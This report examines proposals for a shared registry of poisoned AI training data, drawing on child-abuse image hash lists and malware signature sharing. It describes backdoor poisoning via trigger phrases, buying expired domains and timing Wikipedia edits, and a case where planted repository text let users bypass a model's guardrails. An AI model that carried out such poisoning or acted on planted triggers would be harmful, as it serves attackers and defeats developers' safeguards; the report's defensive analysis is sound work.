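# Shared registries of known poisoned training data

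## What poisoned training data is and what a shared registry would do

Data poisoning means planting material in training data so that a model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. The material can be a text, an image or a fragment of a web page. Each such item is a poisoned document, and all the data a developer trains a model on is its corpus. A shared registry of poisoned training data would be a list of known poison that several AI developers keep jointly, or that another body keeps for them. Each entry would hold a fingerprint of a poisoned document and what its finders know about the poison. The idea borrows from older shared lists, such as the hashes of known child abuse images that online platforms pool and the malware signatures that antivirus firms pool.

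Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish sabotage, which makes a model perform worse, from subversion, which makes it behave in ways that serve the attacker. They think developers would notice sabotage fairly easily, because it lowers scores on ordinary performance tests. A backdoor is a form of subversion and is much harder to notice. The model learns the behaviour from poisoned data but shows it only in response to a particular trigger, which can be a phrase, a topic or any other feature of the input.

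Suppose someone publishes a large number of gardening pages on which praise of turnips always follows the words "marmalade lighthouse". A language model trained on enough of these pages answers questions as usual until a user types "marmalade lighthouse", and then it praises turnips. A tester who does not know the phrase would almost certainly never type it, so the model would pass the test.

*Poison in the Well* (Lohn, 2021), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes a pretrained language model in which researchers had built a backdoor. The model classified reviews as positive or negative normally unless a review contained an odd letter pair such as "cf" or "bb", which let the attacker control the verdict. The backdoor could survive retraining on new data. Poisoning does not always require a trigger or a visible change to the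 data. In another experiment in the brief, researchers altered pictures of frogs almost imperceptibly and left every label correct, yet the model still mistook planes for frogs.

### How a web page ends up in a model

Much of the text in a language model's training data comes from web pages collected by a crawler, a program that follows links and saves what it finds. Some developers run their own crawlers, but much of the material comes from Common Crawl, a free archive of the public web. Common Crawl (2025) reports adding several billion new pages a month. Its collectors deliberately leave the archive uncurated, as *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* (2025) explains, so model builders rely on filtered versions such as C4, RefinedWeb and FineWeb.

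The filtering starts with text extraction, which removes menus, page code and other boilerplate. Quality filters then drop pages that look like junk or that the people who set the rules consider undesirable. Another pass removes duplicates, because much of the web's text is repeated. Training on the remaining text repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of text.

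These stages were built to tidy the data, and a fluent page about turnips should get through all of them. Duplicate removal offers some protection, because if an attacker posted the same text at 1,000 addresses, it would probably leave only one or a few copies. Attackers therefore have a reason to word every page differently even without a registry. This makes a registry less effective, because it works by recognising things that have been seen before.

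How web pages get into a training corpus also matters, because it determines whether two developers receive the same poison. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between datasets that list web addresses, leaving each user to download the current content, and datasets that store a snapshot of the content.

When a dataset is distributed as a list of web addresses, the content at those addresses can change after the maintainer last checked it. Domain names expire, and whoever buys one controls what later visitors download. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of about 40,000 images, or 0.01% of LAION-400M, a public collection of some 400 million captioned images. With $1,000, a buyer could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images in each of the ten datasets they examined. Developers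 who downloaded such a dataset in different months could have different images for the same address, so a fingerprint taken from one developer's copy might match nothing in another's.

Wikipedia publishes periodic snapshots of itself, and a malicious edit that is live when a snapshot is taken stays in that copy for good, even if a volunteer editor reverses it minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated, without making any edits, that a well-timed attacker could have changed 6.5% of the articles in an English snapshot. They added that rate limits and bans would probably hold a real attacker well below that. Everyone who trains on the snapshot gets the same bad text, so a registry would work much like a product recall, warning people who already have the copy.

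When developers rely on the same sources, a flaw in one source can affect many of their products. Lohn compares this risk to Heartbleed, a flaw in a free encryption library maintained by a handful of volunteers. When it was disclosed in 2014, at least 44 of the 100 most visited websites were vulnerable. Poison in a popular crawl could leave models from competing companies with the same backdoor and the same trigger. Banerjee and Aarne sensibly suggest that governments buy AI systems from several developers so that staff can check one system's work against another's. That check is much less useful if all the systems learned from the same poisoned pages.

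In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. Banerjee and Aarne report one from 2025, in which a security researcher known as "Pliny the Liberator", working alone, placed text in public code repositories. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used those repositories to train its R1 model, and the text later let users bypass the model's safety guardrails. Any other developer that had crawled the same repositories would have collected the same text.

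### Three developers and 1,000 pages

Suppose an attacker has placed 1,000 poisoned pages on the web, all worded differently but all containing the trigger phrase "marmalade lighthouse". Developer A finds 300 of them. Developers B and C crawled the same web, so they also have all 1,000 pages in their corpora, but neither has started training. A registry that could help B and C would work in four steps.

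The first task is to find the poison, which A has done for 300 pages. The registry doesn't help with this, because it can only pass on what somebody has already found. Finding poison is also hard. Banerjee and Aarne list it as an open problem whether defenders who already know the bad behaviour can reliably locate the documents that caused it.

Next, A writes registry entries describing the poison. The simplest fingerprint for identifying a poisoned file is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file. The code changes completely if one bit of the file changes. Looser fingerprints also match texts that only resemble the original. An entry could also include the trigger, the behaviour it sets off, the page's address and date, and how sure A is that the page is poison.

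B and C then match the entries against their own corpora. An exact hash misses a page they all hold if their copies of the text differ at all. Two developers who use different extraction software can get slightly different text from the same page. Common Crawl also cut off long files at 1 mebibyte until March 2025 and has cut them off at 5 mebibytes since, so two of its crawls can hold different versions of a long page that never changed.

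Last, B and C act on the matches. Before training, they can delete the pages or set them aside for review. A developer that had already trained on the pages would have a harder time, since deleting a page from the corpus does not remove its effect from the model, but the developer would at least know which phrase to test.

If the entries hold only exact fingerprints and every one matches, B and C each remove 300 poisoned pages and train on the other 700. The registry's recall, the share of poisoned documents it catches, is 30%. Banerjee and Aarne note that Anthropic researchers backdoored models of up to 13 billion parameters with 250 documents. The 700 remaining pages are nearly three times that number, so B and C might well end up with the backdoor anyway.

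Pooling more searches helps, but many pages would still be missed. Suppose B and C also search, and each of the three developers catches a random 30% of the pages, independently of the others. The registry would then cover 1,000 × (1 − 0.7³), or about 657 pages, and miss about 343. Actual coverage would probably be lower, because developers who use similar detection methods tend to find, and miss, the same pages.

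All 1,000 pages do share the trigger. If A has identified it and the attacker spelled it the same way throughout, an entry that records the phrase could lead B and C to the 700 pages that A never found. "Marmalade lighthouse" is easy to search for because almost nobody writes it innocently, but a search for a more common phrase would also return harmless pages. Most of the registry's value therefore depends on whether its entries can lead to poisoned documents that nobody has found yet.

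### A list of bad items and a check for tampering

Hashes are already used to protect training data in a way that is easy to confuse with a registry. An integrity hash is a cryptographic hash computed from a file so that others can later check whether the file has changed. Carlini and colleagues proposed integrity hashes as the defence against changed web addresses. The dataset's maintainer publishes a hash for every image, and users discard any download whose hash differs. Maintainers of six datasets adopted this.

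The check is strict and rejects a lot of good data. Conceptual Captions is a dataset of 3.3 million images first downloaded in 2018. Carlini and colleagues found that 2.9 million of the images were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. The other 1.8 million had changed in some way, and resizing or re-encoding an image is enough to break a match. Applying the check would discard more than 60% of the surviving images.

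If a page was already poisoned when the maintainer hashed it, it will also pass every later integrity check. The open web often has no clean original to compare with, and Carlini and colleagues make this point about Common Crawl, which has no trusted "golden" snapshot. The attacker's 1,000 pages were poisoned from the day they went up, so all of them would pass integrity checks.

When data matches an entry on a list of known bad items, the match signals a problem. A developer learns very little when a page doesn't match, since it may be harmless or may be poison that nobody has reported. With integrity hashes, a mismatch signals the problem. The two defences cover different attacks. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* recommends tamper-proof tracking of everything that goes into training, to stop an attacker from slipping in data that the developer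 never recorded. A registry would offer little protection against an insider who does this, because they can write new poison for a single company. Tracking would miss the turnip pages, because it would log them as legitimate web text.

### Whether such a registry exists

As of October 2026, no developer or industry body appears to have announced a cross-developer registry of poisoned training documents. A private one could exist with little public evidence of it.

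In 2021 Lohn proposed a shared repository of known-good versions of the most important datasets, models and code libraries, with guidelines from the US standards agency NIST, or at least a list of such resources with their fingerprints. This would turn the integrity approach into a national service. It would have caught a doctored copy of a famous dataset, but it made no provision for new web pages, which have no known-good version. Lohn also pointed to TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that ran the only competition he could find for detecting tampered pretrained models. The programme's *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) calls poisoning of web-scale datasets increasingly practical and advises organisations to vet their data sources and track where their data came from. Each organisation can do this alone, and the passage does not propose pooling the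 results.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, has the nearest thing to a working channel. Its members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, and its *FMF Information-Sharing* page lists data poisoning as an example of what the agreement covers. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, written testimony to a US House subcommittee, confirms that all six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) take part. An example on a web page is weak evidence that anyone has ever shared a poisoned document this way, and the Forum's *Progress Update* (2026) singles out chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats instead. Still, the members do share threat data when they want to. Three of them use the Forum to detect attempts to copy their models, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model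 copying in China*. They may have started with copying because it costs them money directly.

A government version has moved slowly. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, through which companies and agencies would share security intelligence. In February 2026 a senior US cybersecurity official described it as the subject of an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). Banerjee and Aarne object that the plan is aimed at critical infrastructure operators that use AI, and want the centre to also include the companies that build the models. Meserole would rather strengthen existing channels than set up new ones.

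Other efforts overlap only partly with a registry. A group of more than 120 technology organisations proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange in August 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* reports that the exchange might publish detection rules, but the exchange is about security incidents with AI systems. The research organisation MITRE catalogues attack techniques, and its entry *Publish Poisoned Datasets* describes the method in general terms but contains nothing that a developer could run against a corpus.

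The list closest in form to a shared poison registry is Common Crawl's "Opt-Out Registry", though it has nothing to do with poison. Published since September 2025, it lists the legal requests Common Crawl has received from publishers who want their material left out, because many downstream users did not know about them. Many developers use Common Crawl's data, including many outside the Forum's six members, so a poison list published there could reach them too, but it could also reach the attacker.

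## Hash lists for child abuse imagery and their use on AI training data

Online platforms have compared uploads with lists of known child abuse images for more than ten years. The organisations behind these lists have had to decide who reviews a suspected image, what an entry contains, how close a match has to be and what a company should do when it finds one. The operators of a poison registry would face the same decisions. Dataset builders have also used the lists to clean AI training data.

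### From the first report to the next match

When a moderator finds a child abuse image on a US company's photo-sharing site, federal law requires the company to report it to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US non-profit, has run since 1998. The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, and the reports from companies contained 61.8 million images, videos and other files.

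Other organisations look for images themselves. Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British non-profit, search the web and take reports from the public, the police and companies. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) runs a crawler called Project Arachnid. By July 2026 it had processed more than 176 billion images and flagged over 126 million images and videos for analysts, according to Project Arachnid's *A world leader in reducing the availability of child sexual abuse material*. The analysts come from 18 organisations in 17 countries.

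Someone then has to look at the image and decide whether it belongs on a list. NCMEC's analysts review each file at least three times before they share its hash with companies. At the IWF, a person grades every image and a separate team checks the grading. This is slow, but it filters out the many reports that are wrong or impossible to confirm. The IWF's *Annual Report 2025* lists 451,210 reports assessed that year, of which analysts confirmed 311,610. Almost a third of the reports would therefore have been a poor basis for a list entry.

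Once reviewers have confirmed the image, software computes its hash and adds it to the list. The IWF's assessors also record how severe the abuse is and what the image shows, using categories that fit several countries' laws, so companies in different countries can use the same list. The IWF's *All-time hash data* counts 3,224,085 hashes at the end of 2025, 317,101 of them new that year. The list had 54 subscribing member organisations. At the same date, NCMEC was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies. C3P had at least 14 million in March 2024, because it supplied that many to LAION (2024), the non-profit behind the LAION-400M image collection.

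Adding these numbers together would count some images more than once, since the organisations exchange entries. In 2019 the IWF made all its PhotoDNA hashes, which also match altered copies, available through NCMEC's platform, according to IWF's *Landmark data sharing agreement to help safeguard victims of sexual abuse imagery* (2019). The IWF's own list then held about 420,000 hashes and has grown more than sevenfold since. Companies contribute hashes too. Google hashes new material it finds and adds some of those hashes to NCMEC's database, according to its *Transparency Report*. Hotlines also exchange material that nobody has fully checked yet. INHOPE's *Annual Report 2025* reports that its network of 57 hotlines exchanged over 4.7 million suspected records that year.

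Exchanging entries works only if everyone can read them. Several companies had developed their own ways of hashing video, and one company's software can't use hashes computed by a different method. The Tech Coalition, an industry group, has been working on this problem with NCMEC, Meta and Google since March 2022. Tech Coalition's *Building bridges between hash systems to combat CSAM* says the project has helped to hash and detect more than 750,000 videos. The IWF keeps the images as well as the hashes. According to IWF's *Our Dynamic Lists*, safety-technology firms can compute their own kind of hash from those images in a secure environment. A poison registry would also benefit from keeping the original documents, because its operators would need them to compute new fingerprints if somebody invented a better method.

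Suppose another user uploads the same image to a different site a year later. The site's software computes the hash, finds it on the list and can block the upload before anyone sees the picture. The company reports the match to the CyberTipline, where software recognises the file too, so NCMEC's staff don't have to view it again.

The same files are often reported many times. Companies sent NCMEC 29.4 million images in 2025, of which 13.9 million, or 48%, were unique. Of the videos, 28% were unique. Images of one child have appeared in submissions more than 1.4 million times over 20 years. The lists are worth maintaining mainly because one careful review can make a very large number of later ones unnecessary.

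More than 2,000 companies have registered to report to NCMEC's CyberTipline, but only 78 use its hash list. Five companies filed over 75% of the reports in 2025, so the gap is smaller than it appears. A poison registry could similarly cover most of the largest models with only a few members.

Concentrix (2024), an outsourcing company, audited the unique images behind NCMEC's list. Its moderators spent three months making their own judgements of the files, reviewing each one twice. NCMEC's *Helping child survivors fight to remove sex abuse images* describes this as the first audit of any such list and calls the results impressive. Because the moderators used NCMEC's own review system and protocols, the audit could show whether NCMEC's analysts had applied the rules correctly, but it would have been a poor way to find faults in the rules.

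### How PhotoDNA compares two images

Because a cryptographic hash finds only exact copies, a list of such hashes would miss many pictures that websites had merely resized or compressed.

A perceptual hash is a short code that stays nearly the same when someone resizes, compresses or slightly edits an image. Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed the best-known one, PhotoDNA, in 2009. Microsoft has never published the full algorithm, but *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA* (Steinebach, 2024) reconstructs the likely steps from public descriptions.

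The software converts the picture to greyscale and shrinks it to 26 by 26 pixels. It then divides the result into 36 overlapping squares of 6 by 6 pixels. In each square it measures how strongly the brightness rises and falls from side to side and from top to bottom. This gives four numbers per square, each between 0 and 255, so the whole hash is a list of 144 numbers. Compression mostly damages fine detail, which the shrinking has already removed, so it has little effect on the hash.

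To compare two images, the software calculates the distance between their hashes. The usual measure is the Euclidean distance:

d(x, y) = √[(x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + … + (x₁₄₄ − y₁₄₄)²]

Identical hashes have a distance of 0. If every number in one hash differs by 10 from the corresponding number in the other, the distance is √(144 × 100), or 120. If every number differs by 15, the distance is 180. The user chooses a threshold and treats any pair with a smaller distance as a match, so a threshold of 150 would match the pair at 120 but not the pair at 180. Microsoft hasn't said which threshold it uses.

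A higher threshold catches more altered copies but also matches more unrelated pictures. Perceptual hashing compares how pictures look, not what they show. *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), a paper from the British communications regulator Ofcom, gives the example that very different photographs of the same hamburger should not match, while very similar photographs of two different hamburgers may.

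### Missed copies and false matches

Steinebach tested PhotoDNA on 2,000 pictures of cheerleaders in similar poses, a fairly hard test because the originals already resemble each other. At a threshold of 150, it matched about 99% of the compressed or resized copies, even after heavy compression. It did much worse on cropped copies, and Steinebach concluded that a threshold loose enough to match them reliably would produce a substantial number of false matches.

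He found no false matches among the 2,000 pictures at any threshold up to 200. He also compared 600 randomly chosen pictures with a collection of 160,000 everyday photographs. The closest pair were colour and black-and-white versions of the same photo. The next closest, at a distance of 221, seemed to come from a series taken within a short time. He recommended a threshold between 150 and 175, but warned that a service checking billions of images a day might need a lower one.

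In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, a paper for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel reached a much harsher conclusion. They ran PhotoDNA on 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces and compared every picture with every other. They had identified 4,629 images that they thought should match another in the collection.

| Threshold | Similar images missed | False matches |
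| --- | --- | --- |
| 150 | 24.1% | 1 |
| 175 | 17.8% | 32 |

Both sets of results could well be right. Steinebach made altered copies of known pictures and checked whether PhotoDNA matched them to the originals. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel also counted two photographs as similar if the person's pose was nearly the same in both. A hash designed to find copies of one photograph can reasonably miss a different photograph taken a moment later. Some of the 24.1% must be such pictures, although the paper does not give their share.

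The difference in false matches is mostly due to scale. A collection of 202,599 pictures contains about 20.5 billion pairs, so 32 false matches is a rate of about one in 640 million. Steinebach's larger test made about 96 million comparisons. At the same rate, he would have expected 0.15 false matches, so we can infer little from his finding none. Faces also seem unusually prone to false matches. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found none in a collection of pictures without people, but they did not have access to actual abuse images.

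A very low error rate per comparison can still produce many false alarms at a large service. The European Commission has repeated an estimate that PhotoDNA wrongly flags no more than one image in 50 billion. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced this estimate to a 2019 report by Farid that does not explain how he got it. Their own result at a threshold of 150, one false match in 20.5 billion comparisons, looks fairly close. But a platform compares each upload with millions of entries, any of which could match by accident. For a collection of 10 million face pictures, slightly smaller than NCMEC's list, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel estimate that 0.05% of pictures would have a false match at a threshold of 150 and 1.6% at 175. A service that checked a million such pictures a day would get 500 false alarms a day at the stricter threshold and 16,000 at the looser one.

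Those figures assume that listed images resemble uploads as closely as celebrity portraits resemble one another, which is probably too pessimistic for a real list. But they don't seem wildly wrong. Meta reported that 0.12% of its matches in 2024 were false positives after appeals, which Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel consider in line with their estimates.

They also tested NeuralHash, which Apple developed in 2021 to find abuse images but dropped for that purpose after strong criticism. It missed 64.7% of the similar faces. They counted only identical hashes as matches, but Apple's design also allowed for nearly identical ones, so a working system would probably have missed fewer. Apple reproduced all of their results.

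None of these tests involved someone deliberately trying to avoid a match. Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024) tested this on 100 pictures in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*. They argue that earlier studies understated the hashes' robustness by giving attackers an unrealistic number of attempts or letting them distort the picture too much. They conclude that PhotoDNA, NeuralHash and PDQ, an open-source hash from Meta, are all notably robust under stricter limits.

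Their results support this for PDQ, where the best attack succeeded on 1% of the pictures. The figure was 28% for NeuralHash and 92% for PhotoDNA. The PhotoDNA result is hard to reconcile with their conclusion. Their proposed defence, which adds random changes to the hash, reduced PhotoDNA's figure to 27%. The hashes did hold up well against forgery, as none of the attacks gave a picture nearly the same hash as another picture the attacker had chosen.

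On a photo-sharing site, a false match can lead to a suspended account or a report about an innocent person. In a training corpus, it usually means losing one harmless picture out of billions. A developer cleaning a corpus can therefore use a much looser matching threshold than a platform can, provided it only deletes what it finds.

### The LAION-5B clean-up

LAION-5B was a public dataset of 5.8 billion links to images on the web, each with a caption. Developers trained the Stable Diffusion image generators on parts of it. LAION had filtered the dataset for abuse images before releasing it, but *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, December 2023) reported that many had got through.

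Thiel, a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory, used PhotoDNA and cryptographic hashes to find images that were already on hash lists. He looked for others with classifiers, which are models trained to recognise a kind of content, and with nearest-neighbour searches. These searches find the images most similar to a given image, usually by comparing embeddings, the lists of numbers a model computes to represent each image. Hash matching found many hundreds of known images, and the other methods found many new candidates that outside organisations then verified. According to LAION, 1,008 of the validated links still worked.

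LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023. It complained that it had heard about the findings from Bloomberg a day before the report came out, although Thiel's team had known about the problem for weeks or even months. Computer security researchers normally warn the people who can fix a problem before making it public. A poison registry would need a similar rule for datasets that many developers use, especially since the attacker would also learn from a public warning which pages somebody had found.

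To clean up LAION-5B, LAION needed to find abuse images without opening any. It already had cryptographic hashes of the dataset's pictures, which it had computed in early 2023 as integrity hashes, the defence that Carlini and colleagues proposed. LAION could therefore compare the whole dataset with lists of abuse-image hashes without visiting any links.

| Source of the hashes | Hashes supplied | Matching links |
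| --- | --- | --- |
| C3P | 14 million | 1,129 |
| IWF | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |

These matches add up to 2,861, but LAION removed 2,236 links, presumably because some links matched more than one list. If so, the C3P and IWF lists together accounted for at most 1,147 of the links, and at least 1,089, almost half, were found only because Thiel had searched this dataset. His 3,114 hashes matched more links than the other 16.2 million hashes combined.

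Developers using a poison registry can expect something similar. A general list allows a quick first pass, but somebody still has to search the corpus itself. The results are then very useful to anyone else who holds the same corpus.

LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound on the links to abuse images known to its partners, and says the result refutes claims that the dataset contained many thousands. Many of the links were probably dead by then, which would make the number too high. The figure is a good count of exact matches, but the true number of abuse images could be higher. LAION matched only exact hashes, so it would have found a resized copy of an image on C3P's list only if Thiel had found that copy first. It could also have missed abuse images that nobody had ever reported.

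LAION then removed many more images than the matches. A classifier had scored each image for how likely it was to be unsafe, and nearly all the known abuse images scored above 0.99. LAION dropped images that scored above 0.95 if their captions also contained suspicious keywords, about 65 million images or 1.1% of the dataset. Almost all of them must have been harmless, or at least legal, but losing them makes little difference to a dataset of this size. A stricter version left out 176 million. The new dataset, Re-LAION-5B, came out in August 2024, and LAION says it contains about 5.5 billion pairs.

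Removing so many harmless images also helped LAION tell other groups what to delete without identifying the abuse images. These groups had their own copies of LAION-5B or datasets derived from it. Publishing a list of the 2,236 links would have created a directory of abuse images, so LAION instead let the groups compare their data with the new version and remove any links no longer in it. The two versions differ by tens of millions of links, which hide the few that led to abuse images.

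A poison registry could use this method by publishing a cleaned version of a popular dataset and letting developers compare it with the original to find what was removed. Attackers would learn much less about which of their pages had been found, but the registry would have to delete a lot of good text to hide the bad. A developer can lose 1% of a huge web crawl without much regret, but might object to losing 1% of a small collection of medical papers.

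LAION recommended that anyone who builds datasets from the web use hash lists from expert organisations, because its own filters had not been reliable enough alone. It also suggested a larger common initiative to make such lists available to researchers, which would be a shared registry for training data, but for abuse images rather than poisoned data.

### Amazon's 1.1 million reports

Amazon did similar scanning but also reported what it found, and its reports were widely misinterpreted. In the first half of 2025 NCMEC received 485,000 reports connected with generative AI, about 380,000 of them from Amazon, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024. The New York Times published the figures in July under a headline about AI-generated abuse images "flooding" the internet, and the press release for a US Senate bill later cited the article.

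In January 2026, Bloomberg reported that Amazon had been checking the training data for its AI models against hashes of known abuse images. According to Amazon, none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Pfefferkorn calculated that at least 78% of the AI-related reports in those six months therefore involved no AI-generated abuse images.

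The confusion came largely from a "Generative AI" checkbox on NCMEC's reporting form. NCMEC told companies in its instructions that ticking the box meant a file was believed to be AI-generated, but companies also ticked it for many other things, including abuse images in training data and users' requests for such images. Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, had found this ambiguity in earlier work and still couldn't tell what Amazon's number meant.

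Many of the matches may also have been wrong. Amazon told Bloomberg that it had deliberately set an over-inclusive threshold, which produced "a high percentage of false positives". Such a threshold is sensible for filtering training data, for the reasons above, but bad for deciding what to report to an organisation that has to look into every case. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it had learned about the false positives only that month, and that Amazon's reports had included neither the file nor its hash.

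By the end of the year Amazon had sent 1.1 million of the 1.5 million AI-related reports, and none of Amazon's reports contained information that anyone could act on, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). Without knowing where an image came from, NCMEC could not pass the case to the right police force or ask a website to remove the image. Other companies sent more than 12,000 reports about abuse images in training data. NCMEC noted significant improvements in Amazon's reports in early 2026.

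The scanning may have worked well for Amazon, since deleting every match would still have protected its models, but the information Amazon passed on was inadequate. Reports of poison could easily have the same problem. For example, a developer might tell a registry that it has found 300,000 suspicious pages but leave out the pages, their addresses, the method it used and how often that method is wrong. Other developers couldn't use such a report, and journalists might mistake it for evidence of a huge attack. A registry should probably refuse such submissions, and its form should distinguish between confirmed poison, matches with existing entries and the output of automatic filters.

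### New images, and what carries over to text

A list of known images cannot contain newly generated ones. The IWF found more than 8,000 AI-generated abuse images and videos in 2025, 14% more than the year before, according to Euronews' *‘Infinite violations’* (2026). In October 2026 the IWF warned that it had found more AI-generated images in the first six months of the year than in all of 2025. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* reports that NCMEC staff have labelled more than 158,000 files as AI-generated since 2023. Companies themselves had marked just over 11,000 that way, so they evidently miss most of these images or don't say when they find them.

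Once reviewers have seen a generated image, they can add it to a list, which will then catch later copies but not newly generated images. For now this is a limited problem for the lists, since 8,000 is small compared with the 317,101 images and videos that the IWF added in 2025. Offenders still share many old files. They want particular images, and an altered image is useful to them only if it still shows the same thing.

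Someone who poisons training data has no such attachment to a particular text, because many different wordings can have the same effect on the model. Once a registry listed one version, the attacker could switch to another and lose nothing. Close to 100% of poison could therefore be new to a registry from the start, whereas more than half of the images that companies send to NCMEC are repeats.

Poisoned pages do get copied, though, when several developers collect them from the same crawl. The attacker can't change copies already in the developers' archives, so a registry entry works for those copies much as it does for an abuse image.

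Abuse-image lists also rest on a firm legal definition. According to the IWF, material that meets Interpol's baseline standard is illegal in all 196 Interpol member countries. Reviewers can disagree about a teenager's age or an unclear picture, but they can usually decide by looking. Poisoned text can be harder to recognize. A poisoned page that praises turnips after the words "marmalade lighthouse" is legal, and a reviewer who read it alone would find nothing wrong with it. They might need to see hundreds of similar pages, or a model trained on them, before they could call it poison.

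The IWF's Keywords List may be a better model for text than its hash list. It collects the words, phrases and codes that offenders use to disguise what they are sharing, and companies can use it to find material that nobody has hashed. A term can be slang for abuse in one language and mean something different in another, so analysts test every term before adding it. A trigger phrase would need the same kind of test, by searching for it in ordinary text to see how many harmless pages contain it.

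## Malware signature databases and files that change with every copy

Malicious software, or malware, is a closer precedent for poisoned text than abuse images are, because someone who spreads malware only needs the program to work and, unlike people who trade abuse images, doesn't care about keeping a particular file. Polymorphic malware changes its own code from copy to copy but still does the same thing, so each victim may receive a file that no antivirus firm has seen.

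### From exact hashes to observed behaviour

Antivirus firms recognise malware by signatures, which are descriptions that software can check a file against. Suppose a thief writes a program that copies the passwords saved in a web browser and sends them to a server. An antivirus firm with one copy of the program could describe it in several ways.

The simplest signature is a cryptographic hash of the whole file. In *The Pyramid of Pain* (2013), the security analyst David Bianco calls hashes the most accurate indicator, because two different files almost never share one. But hashes are so easy to change that Bianco thinks many may not be worth tracking.

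A byte pattern is a sequence of bytes taken from inside the file, such as part of the code that opens the browser's password store. It still matches if the attacker changes other parts of the program, but not if the attacker rewrites that code or encrypts it differently in each copy, as polymorphic malware traditionally does.

A rule combines several features, and analysts often write such rules in a format called YARA. A rule for the password thief might match any small Windows program that contains the server's address and at least two of four code fragments. The rule will still match if one or two of those fragments change.

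A fuzzy hash is a short code that stays similar when the file changes a little. Ssdeep, a common fuzzy hashing tool, cuts the file into pieces at points that depend on the content, computes a short code for each piece and joins the codes into a string. Inserting a few lines near the start changes only the codes for the nearby pieces, so the rest of the string still matches. Small changes scattered through the whole file can defeat it, so a fuzzy hash doesn't always last longer than a good rule, and Bianco puts the two at the same level.

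The last kind of signature describes what the program does when it runs. Security software might watch for any unfamiliar program that reads the password store and then contacts an unknown server. The thief can rewrite every line of code, but a program that steals passwords still has to read them. However, the program has to run before anyone can observe it, and some legitimate programs, such as password managers, do similar things.

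Scanners can detect malware by running a suspicious program and watching what it does. Text has no close equivalent of this test, because a poisoned page does nothing until a developer trains a model on it. Training a test model takes far more computation than running a suspicious program for a minute.

### How a sample becomes a shared signature

An office worker who receives a strange attachment can upload it to VirusTotal, a Google-owned service that checks files with many firms' antivirus software and reports how many of the scanners consider the file malicious. *Reading the Tea Leaves*, a 2019 study of shared threat data by Li, Dunn and colleagues, counted more than 70 scanners on the service. If 40 scanners flag the attachment and one firm's scanner doesn't, that firm has a good reason to examine the file and write its own signature.

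Other channels pass on finished indicators, the industry's word for hashes, internet addresses and other signs of an attack. At the time of the study by Li and colleagues, hundreds of companies could share labelled threat data through Facebook's ThreatExchange. The researchers also used a commercial service that combined more than 100 sources.

Sharing within one company's products can be much faster. Winhelponline describes a Microsoft demonstration in which a user ran a program that Microsoft had never seen. The company's servers couldn't classify the file from its basic details, so the antivirus software sent them the whole file. They classified it as malware about two seconds after the upload, and the software could then block it on every other computer with cloud protection turned on. A demonstration probably shows the system at its best, but this one shows that Microsoft does the demanding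 analysis only once, after which every check is a quick comparison.

Incompatible hashes are a problem for malware lists too, as they were for companies sharing hashes of abuse videos. The lists in the 2019 study used four hash functions, so Li and colleagues looked up the equivalents on VirusTotal, which lists several kinds of hash for each file it holds. They could convert only three of the 267 hashes in one list.

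### How quickly malware outruns its hashes

Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus firm, found an average of 500,000 malicious files a day in 2025, 7% more than in 2024 (*The number of the year*, 2025). That is more than 180 million files in a year, too many for people to have written each one from scratch, so the great majority are presumably variants generated automatically.

The best-known figures on how long a hash stays useful are around ten years old:

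- Palo Alto Networks' *2015 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR)* quotes Verizon's finding that 70% to 90% of malware samples were unique to a single organisation.
- A year later, Palo Alto Networks, which had contributed data, quoted Verizon's next report as finding that "99% of malware hashes are only seen for 58 seconds or less".
- Microsoft's *Windows Defender Antivirus cloud protection service* (2017) put the share of detected malware files seen only once, on a single computer, at about 96%.

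The 58-second figure probably measures much the same thing as the other two, because a file seen only once has a lifespan of zero if lifespan means the time between first and last sighting. All three figures come from companies that sell security products or contribute data to the report, and a high number helps to sell protection against new malware. But the figures agree with one another, and nothing in Kaspersky's latest count suggests that malware has become less varied since.

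Hashes can be more useful than these figures suggest, because the figures count distinct files and a few files can account for most attacks. Suppose 960 malicious files each reach one computer and another 40 each reach 500, for a total of 20,960 attacks. If an antivirus firm added every file to its hash list after the first victim, only 40 of the 1,000 entries, or 4%, would block any later attacks. Those entries would block 40 × 499, or 19,960, attacks, which is 95% of the total.

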